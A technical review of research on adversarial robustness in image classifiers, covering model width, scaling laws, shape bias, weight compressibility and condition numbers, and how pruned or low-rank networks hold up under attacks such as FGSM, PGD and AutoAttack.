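The first experiments on size are now mainly of historical interest. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) varied the width of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, by multiplying the number of filters in every layer by a factor between 0.5 and 2. They trained each version with and without adversarial examples. They measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, because wider networks were also more accurate on clean images.

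Robustness peaked at an intermediate width without adversarial training. With adversarial training, robustness against one-step attacks kept rising with width, and the ratio approached 1 for networks twice the normal size. Robustness against attacks with many steps also generally rose with width, with some exceptions, but no network came close to a ratio of 1.

The difference between the attacks limits what the first result shows. Kurakin and colleagues had trained against a single step towards the class that the network ranked as least likely. At a perturbation size of 8/255, this training raised the normal-sized network's accuracy under the same attack from 27.2% to 74.5%. When the attacker repeated the step, accuracy was 3.0% with adversarial training and 1.8% without it. Training on multi-step attacks did not help either, and the researchers suggested that it might need much larger models.

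Kurakin and colleagues also found that a robustness ratio can be misleadingly high. A network trained on FGSM images reached 88.7% accuracy on FGSM images with a perturbation size of 8/255, but only 76.6% on clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and the network had apparently learned to infer the label from the perturbation. They called this label leaking, and avoided it in the width experiments by using an attack that doesn't need the correct label.

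Mądry and colleagues succeeded with multi-step attacks a year later, but found that small networks could not learn from them. They started with an MNIST network with two filters in its first layer, four in its second and a layer of 64 units, then repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits accurately, but when trained against PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, they gave every image the same label. The loss on attacked training images fell as the networks grew.

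They explained this geometrically. A simple boundary may separate two sets of points, but to resist an ℓ∞ attack, the network has to separate small boxes around those points, and the boundary may have to bend to avoid cutting through the boxes. A network too small to represent such a boundary can still prevent attacks from changing its answer by giving every input the same answer.

Bubeck and Sellke later compared these results with their law. In the MNIST experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10%, the result of always choosing the same digit, to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at three million. Under the law, a robust network would need at least one to ten million parameters if the 60,000 digits effectively varied in 15 to 150 dimensions.

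Bubeck and Sellke called the comparison highly speculative, with good reason. The law concerns training error and ℓ2 steepness, while the experiments measured accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks. The choice of effective dimension matters even more. For ImageNet, they assumed a couple of thousand dimensions and concluded that good robust models might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when robustly trained networks had 0.1 to 1 billion. But they also cited an estimate of about 40 dimensions. Multiplying by 14 million images would then give a requirement of about 560 million parameters, which is within the range researchers had already reached.

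### The objection from stronger attacks

Mądry and colleagues found that wider networks were somewhat more robust to one-step attacks, even without adversarial training. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) tested this with stronger attacks in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*. They trained convolutional networks of increasing width on clean images from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Wider networks resisted FGSM and PGD better, but not the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the class scores instead of the training loss. Sun and colleagues concluded that greater capacity does not bring real robustness.

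The gradient of the loss also shrank as the networks got wider, which can mislead an attacker. When a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.999999, its loss is almost zero and its gradient is about a million times smaller than it would be for a badly wrong answer. FGSM and PGD still work with a small gradient until the computer rounds it to zero. They then fail, as plain PGD does against JPEG's rounding, even though an adversarial example may be close by.

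The objection is convincing for the apparent gains against FGSM and PGD, but less convincing as proof that width has no effect. The Carlini–Wagner attack normally searches for the smallest successful change without a fixed limit, so a high success rate doesn't show whether the attack needed larger changes to fool wider networks. The experiments also do not affect Mądry's main finding, because Sun and colleagues did not train their networks adversarially.

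In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues added large numbers of generated images to the training data, and the networks' accuracy under attack eventually rose towards 100%. The gradients vanished here too, but this time the team interpreted the result as real robustness. That now seems doubtful, since later networks trained adversarially with far more generated images remained well short of 100% on CIFAR-10.

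### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness grows with model size, the amount of training data and the quality of that data. They adversarially trained eight convolutional networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million CIFAR-10-style pictures from image generators. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. For data of a given quality, they fitted the loss with the formula

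L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α, β and E are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite.

Under the formula, the number of parameters (N) and the number of training images (D) should grow at about the same rate when the generated images are good. With a hundred times more computation, the best network has about 9 times as many parameters and trains on about 11 times as many images. With the poorest images, most of the extra computation should go to a larger network, because more bad data helps less.

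Bartoldson and colleagues tested the recommendations by training new networks and attacking them with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that the public leaderboard RobustBench uses. The best earlier network with a comparable design had 267 million parameters, too many for its training data, and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. With the same amount of training computation, their network of 79 million parameters, trained on more images, reached 71.59%. A larger network trained on 500 million images reached 73.71%, a record in 2024, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

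Larger models are therefore more robust, but only with enough data, and the returns diminish. The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human accuracy on these images would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. Such a long extrapolation could easily be wrong, though three different ways of fitting the data led to similar conclusions.

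The law of robustness doesn't predict these figures. For 100 million images and 316 million parameters, √(nd/p) is about 31, a much stricter minimum than for the original 50,000 images. But the law applies only to models that fit their training labels more closely than the noise level, and the networks in the scaling experiments had little opportunity to memorize noise because they saw nearly every image only once.

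### Images that no longer match their labels

The predicted ceiling could come from a weakness in the networks or in the test. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their team to label the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4, a general-purpose model that accepts images, would have scored 85.31%.

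The researchers classed 727 of the images as invalid, because too few of the human and GPT-4 answers matched the original label. In 39% of these, the attack led most people to the same wrong answer as the network. The others no longer showed any clear object. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

An attack on a robust network can change what a picture shows, even within the usual limit on perturbation size, which fits the finding that perturbations made to fool adversarially trained networks contain more coarse patterns that people can see. A perfect score on this benchmark is therefore neither possible nor desirable.

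The attacks targeted the network rather than people, so the 90.46% figure does not measure human robustness. The three people also misclassified some of the clean versions of these small images, so the attack does not account for all of their errors. The close match with the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence.

### Capacity and in-context learning

*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) extends the argument about size to language models, although it concerns a different kind of attack. It studies in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, in a simplified transformer with one layer of linear attention. Each task is to predict y from x, where y is a weighted sum of the entries of x plus noise, and the weights differ from task to task. The adversary shifts the distribution of tasks by up to a distance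 ρ, rather than altering any input, so the model is tested on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

The paper bounds the worst-case error by the normal error plus

C₁ · ρ · √(d/m) + C₂ · ρ²/√k

and a small remainder, where m is the dimension of each attention head, k is the number of examples in the prompt, and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on ρ, m or k. From the first term, the authors conclude that the largest shift a model can tolerate grows in proportion to √m. Quadrupling m would double it.

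This conclusion can hold only over a limited range. The second term doesn't contain m, so once it dominates, a larger model has no better guarantee. The source of the factor √(d/m) is also unclear. The paper attributes it to a lemma whose bound doesn't contain m, and the optimal predictor in the theory is ridge regression, a standard statistical method whose formula doesn't contain m either. The paper does report that its main derivations were checked with a proof assistant.

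When m was raised from 4 to 1,024 in experiments on artificial tasks, the tolerated shift grew roughly as m^0.45, close to the predicted square root. Results from 21 language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters were qualitatively consistent with the theory, provided the models could learn from examples at all. Neither the theory nor the experiments concern small changes to an image, so they lend little support to the idea that larger classifiers resist adversarial examples.

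### Shape bias and reliance on fine detail

Larger models could become more robust by relying less on fine detail. The width experiments of Kurakin, Mądry and Sun did not test this, because they measured accuracy under attack and not which frequencies the models relied on. The best-known evidence about scale comes from ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters that Google researchers introduced in 2023 and that had a shape bias of 87%.

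Researchers measure shape bias with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the percentage of shape matches among the answers that match either the shape or the texture. If a model answers "cat" for 435 of 1,000 such pictures, "elephant" for 65 and something else for the other 500, its shape bias is 87%, even though half of its answers match neither the shape nor the texture.

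A high shape bias doesn't necessarily mean that a model ignores fine detail and is therefore robust, because texture isn't the same as high spatial frequency. A zebra's stripes can be many pixels wide, and a sharp outline contains a lot of fine detail. A model that recognizes objects only by thin edges would have a high shape bias and also be very sensitive to high frequencies.

A model that relies more on shape than on texture can still be easy to fool. Suppose a linear model scores 32×32 grey images that each contain a shape pattern of amplitude 0.005 and a separate texture pattern of amplitude 0.2. If its weights have size 1 for each pixel of the shape pattern and 0.01 for each pixel of the texture pattern, the shape contributes 1,024 × 1 × 0.005 ≈ 5.1 to the score and the texture contributes 1,024 × 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 2.0. The shape therefore determines the answer whenever the two disagree,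 so the shape bias is 100%. Yet an attacker who changes every pixel by 8/255 can shift the score by about 32, which is enough to reverse any answer.

Conversely, a classifier that looks only for broad, high-contrast stripes would have a shape bias of zero, but small changes to the pixels would rarely change its prediction.

Shape bias measures whether a model follows shape or texture when the two conflict, frequency sensitivity measures its response to one wave at a time, and robust accuracy measures its accuracy under the worst image change within a size limit. The ViT-22B result therefore shows that a very large model can prefer shape to texture, as people do, but it does not establish that the model relies less on fine detail or resists attack.

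Results from one model also cannot show that size caused the preference. ViT-22B is a transformer, and attacks on transformers use lower frequencies than attacks on convolutional networks, even when both networks are small. A fair test of size would keep the architecture and training data fixed, vary only the width, and measure both the frequencies that attacks use and the smallest perturbation that succeeds.

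## How compression concentrates sensitivity in a few directions

The law of robustness depends on how many parameters a model has, while compression depends on how their sizes are distributed. If a few neurons or singular directions hold most of a layer's weight, an engineer can remove the rest with little loss in performance. This concentration is called structured compressibility. Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues argued in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that it also makes a network easier to attack, because the network becomes very sensitive to changes in a few directions. The argument applies to a compressible network even if nobody compresses it.

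### Two matrices of equal size

The singular value decomposition breaks a weight matrix W into perpendicular input directions vᵢ, matching output directions uᵢ, and singular values σᵢ, ordered from largest to smallest. W multiplies the input's component along each vᵢ by σᵢ and sends the result out along uᵢ. The ℓ2 operator norm of W is σ₁. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, equals √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

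A 4×4 matrix with singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) and one with (2, 0, 0, 0) both have a Frobenius norm of 2. A random perturbation of length 1 has, on average, a quarter of its squared length along each input singular direction, so the mean squared length of the output is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1 for the first matrix and 4/4 = 1 for the second. An attacker who can choose the direction, however, can double the perturbation's length in the second matrix by aligning it with the first right singular vector, while the first matrix leaves the length of every perturbation unchanged. In a layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs, the largest possible magnification is 1 if all the singular values are 1, and 20 if the same Frobenius norm is concentrated in one singular value. The concentrated layer is also very easy to compress, since 801 numbers can replace its 160,000 weights.

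A larger worst-case amplification does no harm if the layer amplifies the image by the same factor. Suppose an image has length 1 and a perturbation along v₁ has length 0.1. If the image also lies along v₁, the second matrix doubles both, so the perturbation is still 10% of the image's length. If the image is spread evenly over all four directions, its output has length 1 under either matrix, but the second matrix stretches the perturbation to 0.2, or 20% of the image's length.

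### Measuring compressibility

For a list of numbers θ, let θₖ be the same list with only its k largest entries kept and the others set to zero. Barsbey and colleagues call the list (q, k, η)-compressible if

‖θ − θₖ‖_q / ‖θ‖_q ≤ η.

(η replaces the original notation ε, which denotes the perturbation budget here.) With q = 1, η is the share of the list's total that compression would discard. Keeping the two largest entries (k = 2) of (10, 2, 1, 1) discards 2 out of 14, so η is about 0.14. It is also 0.14 for (6, 6, 1, 1), although only the first list has a single dominant entry. The lists differ in their spread β, which is 1 minus the ratio of the k-th largest entry to the largest. β is 0.8 for the first list and 0 for the second.

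They applied this measure to a layer's singular values and to its row norms. A layer whose singular values score as highly compressible is nearly low-rank. Each row of W holds the weights leading into one neuron, and its norm ν is the sum of their absolute values. If a few rows dominate, the other neurons can be removed. Row norms also determine how well an ℓ∞ attack works on the layer. A sign step of size ε, as in FGSM, can shift a neuron's sum by up to ε · ν, so the ℓ∞ operator norm ‖W‖_∞ is the largest row norm.

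For a layer with h rows and h columns, the bounds are

‖W‖₂ ≤ (1 − η_σ)/(1 − β_σ) · (√h / k_σ) · ‖W‖_F

‖W‖_∞ ≤ (1 − η_ν)/(1 − β_ν) · ((√(h·k_r) + h·η_r) / k_ν) · ‖W‖_F.

The subscript σ marks the values of k, η and β for the singular values, and ν marks those for the row norms, both with q = 1. The values k_r and η_r describe how compressible each row is, with q = 2. Doubling all the weights doubles an operator norm but doesn't change compressibility, so the bounds separate structure from scale by putting all of the scale into ‖W‖_F.

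The first bound follows from two inequalities. Each of the k leading singular values is at least (1 − β)σ₁, and together they make up a share 1 − η of the sum of all h singular values, so k(1 − β)σ₁ is at most (1 − η) times that sum. The sum is at most √h · ‖W‖_F.

An upper bound that rises with compressibility doesn't show that the norm itself rises. For the matrix with singular values (2, 0, 0, 0) and k = 1, the bound is 4, which is looser than the elementary fact that σ₁ never exceeds ‖W‖_F = 2. The lower bound in the paper's appendix is more useful for the argument:

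‖W‖₂ ≥ √((1 − h·η_σ²) / k_σ) · ‖W‖_F.

The k leading singular values contribute at most k·σ₁² to ‖W‖_F², and the rest contribute at most h·η² · ‖W‖_F². With η = 0, the resulting lower bound on σ₁ is exactly 2 for the concentrated matrix (k = 1) and exactly 1 for the even one (k = 4). So if the Frobenius norm is fixed and a few singular values account for nearly all of it, the worst case must be large. But the bound is informative only when η is below 1/√h, which is 5% for a layer of width 400.

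Sparsity within a row has the opposite effect from sparsity across rows. A row with four weights of ½ and a row with a single nonzero weight of 1 both have Euclidean length 1, but the absolute values of the weights sum to 2 in the first row and 1 in the second. Scattered zeros can therefore protect a layer against ℓ∞ attacks. In the experiments, a penalty on the absolute size of individual weights offset the harm from row compressibility, but it did not help when the singular values were concentrated.

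*Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility in Neural Networks* is about the compression of features inside a network, not about how compressible its weights are, although its title sounds like the same idea.

### From one layer to the adversarial loss

The product of the layers' operator norms is an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, and Szegedy and colleagues used this bound for AlexNet. The product equals the true worst case only if a change that leaves each layer along its most magnified output direction enters the next along that layer's most sensitive input direction. Take two layers, each with singular values (2, 0, 0, 0), and no activation function between them. The product of their norms is 4. The true worst case is 4 if the first layer's u₁ coincides with the second layer's v₁, 2 if they are 60° apart, and 0 if they are at right angles.

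Barsbey and colleagues corrected for this with an alignment term A(l) between 0 and 1 for layers l and l + 1. It compares the leading directions of the two layers, takes the worst case over every pattern of active and inactive neurons, and includes a remainder that vanishes as η approaches 0. For a network with λ hidden layers, the ℓ2 bound is

L̂ = ‖W¹‖ · A(1) · ‖W²‖ · A(2) · … · A(λ − 1) · ‖W^λ‖,

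with each norm replaced by its compressibility bound. In the ℓ∞ version, a layer may belong to only one aligned pair, so some of the alignment terms are 1.

The last step goes from the Lipschitz constant to the loss. For a two-class problem with logistic loss and final-layer weights c,

adversarial loss ≤ ordinary loss + ε · L̂ · ‖c‖,

where ‖c‖ is the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 attacks and the sum of absolute values for ℓ∞ attacks. An attack of size ε moves the last hidden layer by at most ε · L̂, the final weights turn that into a score change of at most ε · L̂ · ‖c‖, and the logistic loss never rises by more than the score changes.

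This limits the damage an attack can do, and compressibility raises the limit, but it doesn't prove that any attack reaches that limit. The lower bound holds for each layer but not necessarily for the whole network, because poorly aligned layers can cancel each other's sensitivity. The theory also covers only fully connected networks with rectifiers. Experiments are needed to test whether compressible networks are easier to fool.

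### Tests of the mechanism

The cleanest test used MNIST and a network with one hidden layer of 400 units. Barsbey and colleagues penalised the first layer's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, and rescaled the layer at every step to keep its Frobenius norm constant. Under that constraint, the penalty favours concentrating the layer's weight in a few directions. For example, the singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) give the same Frobenius norm, but the first set adds up to 4 and the second to only 2. With stronger penalties, the networks tolerated the removal of more singular directions, but their accuracy under attack fell dramatically. The attacks also changed the hidden layer's activity more, relative to its activity on the clean image, which shows that the network was magnifying the attack more than the image.

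The attacks also pointed more towards the leading singular directions. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, 100 attacks on an unpenalized network used all 20 leading directions, while 100 attacks on a penalized one concentrated on a few. On one image, PGD settled on v₁ within six steps. An attack that used only the output scores and estimated gradients from random trial changes needed about 200. This alignment is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gradient that passes back through W is a sum of the directions vᵢ weighted by their singular values. When one singular value dominates, almost any gradient points along v₁, whether or not the attack succeeds.

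To test the bound, the researchers turned MNIST into a two-class problem (digits 0–4 against 5–9) and trained networks with two hidden layers of 300 units, varying the rank of the layers. The correlation between the bound and the measured gap between adversarial and ordinary loss was 0.947. The bound was about ten times the gap, so it can be used to rank these networks but not to predict their losses. Since the networks differed mainly in rank, other quantities that change steadily with rank might correlate just as well. The layers' norms rose with compressibility, but their alignment followed no consistent pattern, so the norms probably account for most of the correlation.

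The effect also appears in networks that the theory doesn't cover. Barsbey and colleagues took a Swin Transformer, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it further on SVHN with a penalty that pushes whole rows of weights towards zero. They did not prune it. Their attacks could change each input by at most 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Penalty strength | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Adversarial minus ordinary loss |
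|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.9% | 38.4% | 0.505 |
| 0.01 | 88.0% | 32.6% | 0.554 |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 15.5% | 0.726 |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 8.3% | 0.792 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, so the loss of robustness isn't a side effect of a generally worse classifier. Compressibility similarly reduced the robustness of adversarially trained networks, although these were more robust overall. The effect also carried over when the researchers trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, froze them and fitted only a new final layer for CIFAR-10. The more compressible networks were again easier to fool.

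A weak row penalty can still improve robustness. The ordinary form of the penalty shrinks the weights as well as concentrating them, and at very low strengths it made a ResNet-18 slightly more robust. At higher strengths, the harm from concentration outweighed this benefit. Raising the learning rate without changing the penalty also improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks at first, but robustness fell once the rows became more compressible.

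### Universal perturbations

If a network is highly sensitive in the same direction for every image, a single perturbation along that direction should fool it on many images. Larger weights give no reason to expect this, because they don't favour any direction over the others. Barsbey and colleagues used this difference to separate the effects of structure and scale. They trained two series of fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. In the first, they increased the row penalty from one network to the next and held each layer's Frobenius norm fixed. In the second, they used no row penalty and increased the value at which they fixed the norm.

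Both changes made the networks easier to fool with perturbations computed separately for each image, but only compressibility also made them vulnerable to universal perturbations. The result was qualitatively the same for ResNet-18. Conversely, ResNet-18 networks trained against universal perturbations ended up with a much smaller spread β than those trained against per-image ones, so training had evened out their dominant rows.

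This result is better support for the mechanism than the alignment of attacks, since a simple increase in overall sensitivity would not predict it. The networks in the second series had no bias terms, so doubling a layer's weights after training would double every score without changing any predicted label. The larger norm must therefore have reduced robustness by leading training to a different function. For the same reason, a bound on the loss, which grows with the weights, can't be read directly as a bound on accuracy.

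### Condition numbers in low-rank and sparse networks

Other researchers have explained the fragility of compressed networks by the condition number of their weight matrices, usually the largest singular value divided by the smallest. This number bounds the ratio of the relative change in a layer's output to the relative change in its input. *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space* (2018) had already proposed lowering it to limit the effect of adversarial perturbations on a layer's output.

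Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023), in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, extended the idea to whole networks. They bounded a network's condition number by the product of its layers' condition numbers and a factor for the activation functions. When they trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, the condition numbers grew moderately in the full-size network but exploded under three low-rank methods that removed 80% of the parameters. Savostianova and colleagues argued that the remaining singular values grow very large to make up for the missing parameters.

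Their remedy is to write each layer as W = USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and S is a small square matrix, and to clip the singular values of S to a narrow band after each training step, so that the largest is at most 1 + τ times the smallest. The table gives results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 under FGSM with a perturbation budget of 0.006, about 1.5/255.

| Network | Parameters removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
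|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Full-size, all condition numbers 1 | 0% | 89.7% | 45.1% |
| Plain low-rank | 50% | 90.0% | 38.6% |
| Clipped low-rank, τ = 0.1 | 50% | 91.2% | 52.1% |
| Clipped low-rank, τ = 0 | 50% | 91.3% | 41.6% |
| Plain low-rank | 80% | 88.1% | 32.3% |
| Clipped low-rank, τ = 0.1 | 80% | 90.6% | 37.6% |
| Clipped low-rank, τ = 0 | 80% | 90.5% | 42.4% |

Clipping clearly helped the low-rank networks, at least against this one-step attack. But a lower condition number didn't always make a network more robust. The full-size network with perfect conditioning was slightly less robust than the standard one, and with half the parameters removed, the perfectly conditioned network did more than 10 points worse than the one with τ = 0.1.

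Part of the difficulty is how the condition number is defined. It is usually the largest singular value divided by the smallest, but a low-rank matrix has singular values of zero, so Savostianova and colleagues divide by the smallest nonzero one. By their measure, the matrices with singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have the ideal condition number of 1, although the second can amplify a perturbation twice as much. The measure also doesn't account for the parts of the input that a low-rank layer discards. Suppose an image has components (0.1, 1, 0, 0) along v₁ to v₄. The second matrix reduces it to an output of length 0.2. A perturbation of 0.01 along v₁ is about 1% of the image, but it changes the output by 0.02, or 10%. The relative change grows because the layer discards most of the image but none of the perturbation, and clipping the singular values doesn't prevent this.

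Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, studied the removal of individual weights. They started from *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018), which bounds a network's average local Lipschitz constant when weights are removed at random. The bound falls as more weights are removed, which suggests that sparsity should improve robustness. Feng and colleagues added that extreme sparsity can set whole rows or columns of a weight matrix to zero. The smallest singular value is then zero, and because they include zero singular values, the condition number is infinite. They proposed that this is why moderate sparsity can make a network more robust while extreme sparsity makes it fragile.

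Their main theorem relates the two quantities by

L / (2‖W‖) ≤ κ(W),

where L is the local Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores and κ is the condition number. For a single linear layer, this can't support the explanation. L is at most 2‖W‖ there, so the left side is never above 1, and a condition number is never below 1. The inequality holds however sparse the layer is. A high condition number also needn't mean a worse worst case: changing the singular values from (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 0.001) raises κ from 1 to 2,000, but the greatest magnification is still 2.

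Feng and colleagues' remedy was to add a penalty on the logarithm of each layer's squared Frobenius norm. For a pruned WideResNet on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 49.9% to 54.1% with 90% of the weights removed, and from 45.6% to 53.5% with 95% removed. The gain was larger at the higher sparsity, as their account predicts, and they reported low condition numbers during training. But the penalty acts on the size of the weights, and halving every weight in a layer doesn't change the layer's condition number, so smaller operator norms could explain the improvement equally well.

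### Sensitive directions and spatial frequency

None of these bounds depends on spatial frequency. Singular values measure how strongly a layer responds to its input directions, whatever those directions look like as pictures. For example, a layer that takes a row of four pixels and has singular values (2, 0, 0, 0) could be sensitive to (½, ½, ½, ½), which brightens all the pixels evenly, or to (½, −½, ½, −½), the finest pattern that four pixels can hold. The spectral compressibility, the ℓ2 operator norm and the resulting bound are the same in both cases. Row norms don't depend on frequency either, because they don't depend on the signs of the weights.

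The most disruptive input to a linear convolutional network is a single wave, but even then its frequency depends on the trained weights. Compression could therefore concentrate a network's sensitivity in low-frequency patterns as easily as in high-frequency ones. Luo accordingly treats the link between Lipschitz continuity and input frequency as a separate research question.

Barsbey and colleagues measured how closely attacks aligned with the leading singular directions, but not which spatial frequencies those directions contained. A simple way to find out would be to take the Fourier transform of the first layer's leading directions at several levels of compressibility.

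## Pruned, quantized and low-rank networks under attack

If compression concentrates a network's sensitivity in a few directions, compressed networks should be easier to fool. In experiments, some of them are, but how much robustness they lose depends on the compression method and how much of the network it removes. A weak attack can make a compressed network look more robust than the original.

### The early disagreement about sparsity

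The first studies disagreed about whether pruning helps or harms robustness. For *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018), Guo, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. They set the smallest third of the weights to zero, retrained the network, and repeated both steps many times. They measured robustness by accuracy under FGSM and by the average ℓ2 length of the change the DeepFool attack needed to fool the network. DeepFool treats the classifier as locally linear and moves the image towards the nearest decision boundary.

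Both measures improved as the networks became sparser, then worsened past a threshold. A penalty on neuron activity had a similar effect. In LeNet-300-100, a small fully connected network, accuracy under FGSM rose from 28.6% to 39.9% as the share of inactive neurons before the last layer rose from 45% to 76%, then fell to 21.0% when the share reached 95%. Robustness sometimes fell sharply before clean accuracy did, so an engineer who monitors only clean accuracy can prune too far without noticing.

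Guo and colleagues also tested two ready-made networks with extreme sparsity.

| MNIST network | Weights removed | Accuracy under FGSM | Average ℓ2 change needed by DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The sparse LeNet-300-100 was more robust than the original by one measure and less robust by the other, perhaps partly because the measures use different norms. Guo and colleagues proved that a linear classifier's robustness to ℓ∞ attacks is tied to the sum of its weights' absolute values, which pruning tends to reduce relative to the weights' Euclidean length. They found no such link between sparsity and robustness to ℓ2 attacks. The number of steps may also matter, since FGSM takes one and DeepFool takes several.

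In 2019, Shaokai Ye and colleagues reported that small networks could not be both accurate and robust. This can be reconciled with Guo's earlier result because Ye's networks were trained on adversarial images and Guo's were not. Adversarial training requires a more complicated decision boundary, which Mądry and colleagues had already found that very small networks could not learn.

Attack strength also explains some of the conflict. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which pruning whole structures made networks more robust even without adversarial training. It points out that the study used only the single-step FGSM attack, so the improvement may not be real. Clean accuracy can also distort a comparison. A network that already gets most images wrong has few correct answers to lose, so an attack seems to do it little harm.

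### Removing single weights from robust networks

Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 methods for pruning a network while preserving its robustness. Only nine had been tested with AutoAttack, although some of the others were older than the attack. The researchers then reran the methods that had usable code and attacked the resulting networks with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after the methods removed individual weights.

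| Method | Before pruning | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.5% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| HYDRA | 46.9% | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| RADMM | 44.4% | 43.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| PwoA | 49.5% | 45.4% | 41.3% | 29.0% |
| FlyingBird | – | 46.5% | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| Smallest weights first | – | 39.7% | 37.6% | 30.0% |
| Smallest weights first, with LAMP | – | 42.2% | 39.9% | 37.0% |

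The first four methods prune a network that has already had adversarial training. They lost 0.7 to 4.1 points at 90% sparsity and 4.0 to 20.5 points at 99%. FlyingBird has no figure before pruning because it removes and restores weights throughout training.

HARP and FlyingBird, the only methods above 40% at the highest sparsity, both optimize how much to remove from each layer. LAMP also sets a separate sparsity for each layer, but calculates it without extra training. It raised the robust accuracy of plain magnitude pruning by seven points at 99% sparsity, enough to beat PwoA, which trains the pruned network to imitate the original. A network's total sparsity therefore predicts its robustness poorly unless one also knows how the zeros are distributed across its layers.

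Results on SVHN look more like Guo's. HARP raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 42.1% to 45.4% at 90% sparsity and 46.0% at 95%, but lowered it to 34.4% at 99%. However, Piras and colleagues had trouble training several methods on SVHN and based their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10. The pruned networks also had further adversarial training after pruning, which could explain some of the gain.

The difference between attacks was as large as many of the differences between methods. The PGD robust accuracies reported in the original papers were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than those Piras and colleagues measured with AutoAttack. For TwinRep at 90% sparsity, the published figure was 49.3%, compared with 42.9% under AutoAttack. Testing an original network with AutoAttack and its pruned version with PGD could easily make pruning look harmless.

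The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. Piras and colleagues compared HARP, HYDRA and FlyingBird across many budgets, using an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the network. HARP was the most robust against small changes and HYDRA against large ones, while FlyingBird typically led only in a narrow range around 8/255, the budget that most papers report.

On easier data, pruning may have almost no effect. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, adversarially trained a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST, removed up to 80% of its weights and retrained it. Under PGD with a budget of 0.3, its accuracy stayed between 89.6% and 92.3%, with no clear trend. Clean accuracy stayed at about 98%.

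Retraining is probably essential to that result. To imitate hardware faults, Dangarikar and Merkel also set 40% of the unpruned network's weights to zero at random, without retraining. Average clean accuracy fell to 70%, with a standard deviation of 31 points across five runs, and accuracy under PGD fell to 60%. Zeroing weights at random does more harm than removing the smallest ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, but it does show that the number of missing weights alone is a poor predictor of accuracy.

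### Removing filters and lowering the rank

Removing whole filters saves more computing time on ordinary hardware than removing single weights, but it usually reduces robustness more. At 90% sparsity on the same ResNet-18 test, HARP's robust accuracy was 41.6% with filter pruning and 45.4% with single-weight pruning. The corresponding figures were 37.3% and 43.7% for RADMM, and 28.6% and 45.4% for PwoA. TwinRep was the exception, with 44.3% for filters and 42.9% for single weights. The general pattern fits the theory of sensitive directions, but filter pruning also gives a method less freedom to choose what to keep, which could also explain the lower robustness.

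In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey and colleagues tested filter pruning on two adversarially trained ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10. They had trained one with a penalty that concentrated its weight in a few filters. At every level of pruning, this compressible network was no more accurate than the unpruned ordinary network, with or without an attack. But the ordinary network lost accuracy much faster as they removed filters. An engineer who plans to prune heavily may therefore still prefer the compressible network, even though it is less robust before pruning.

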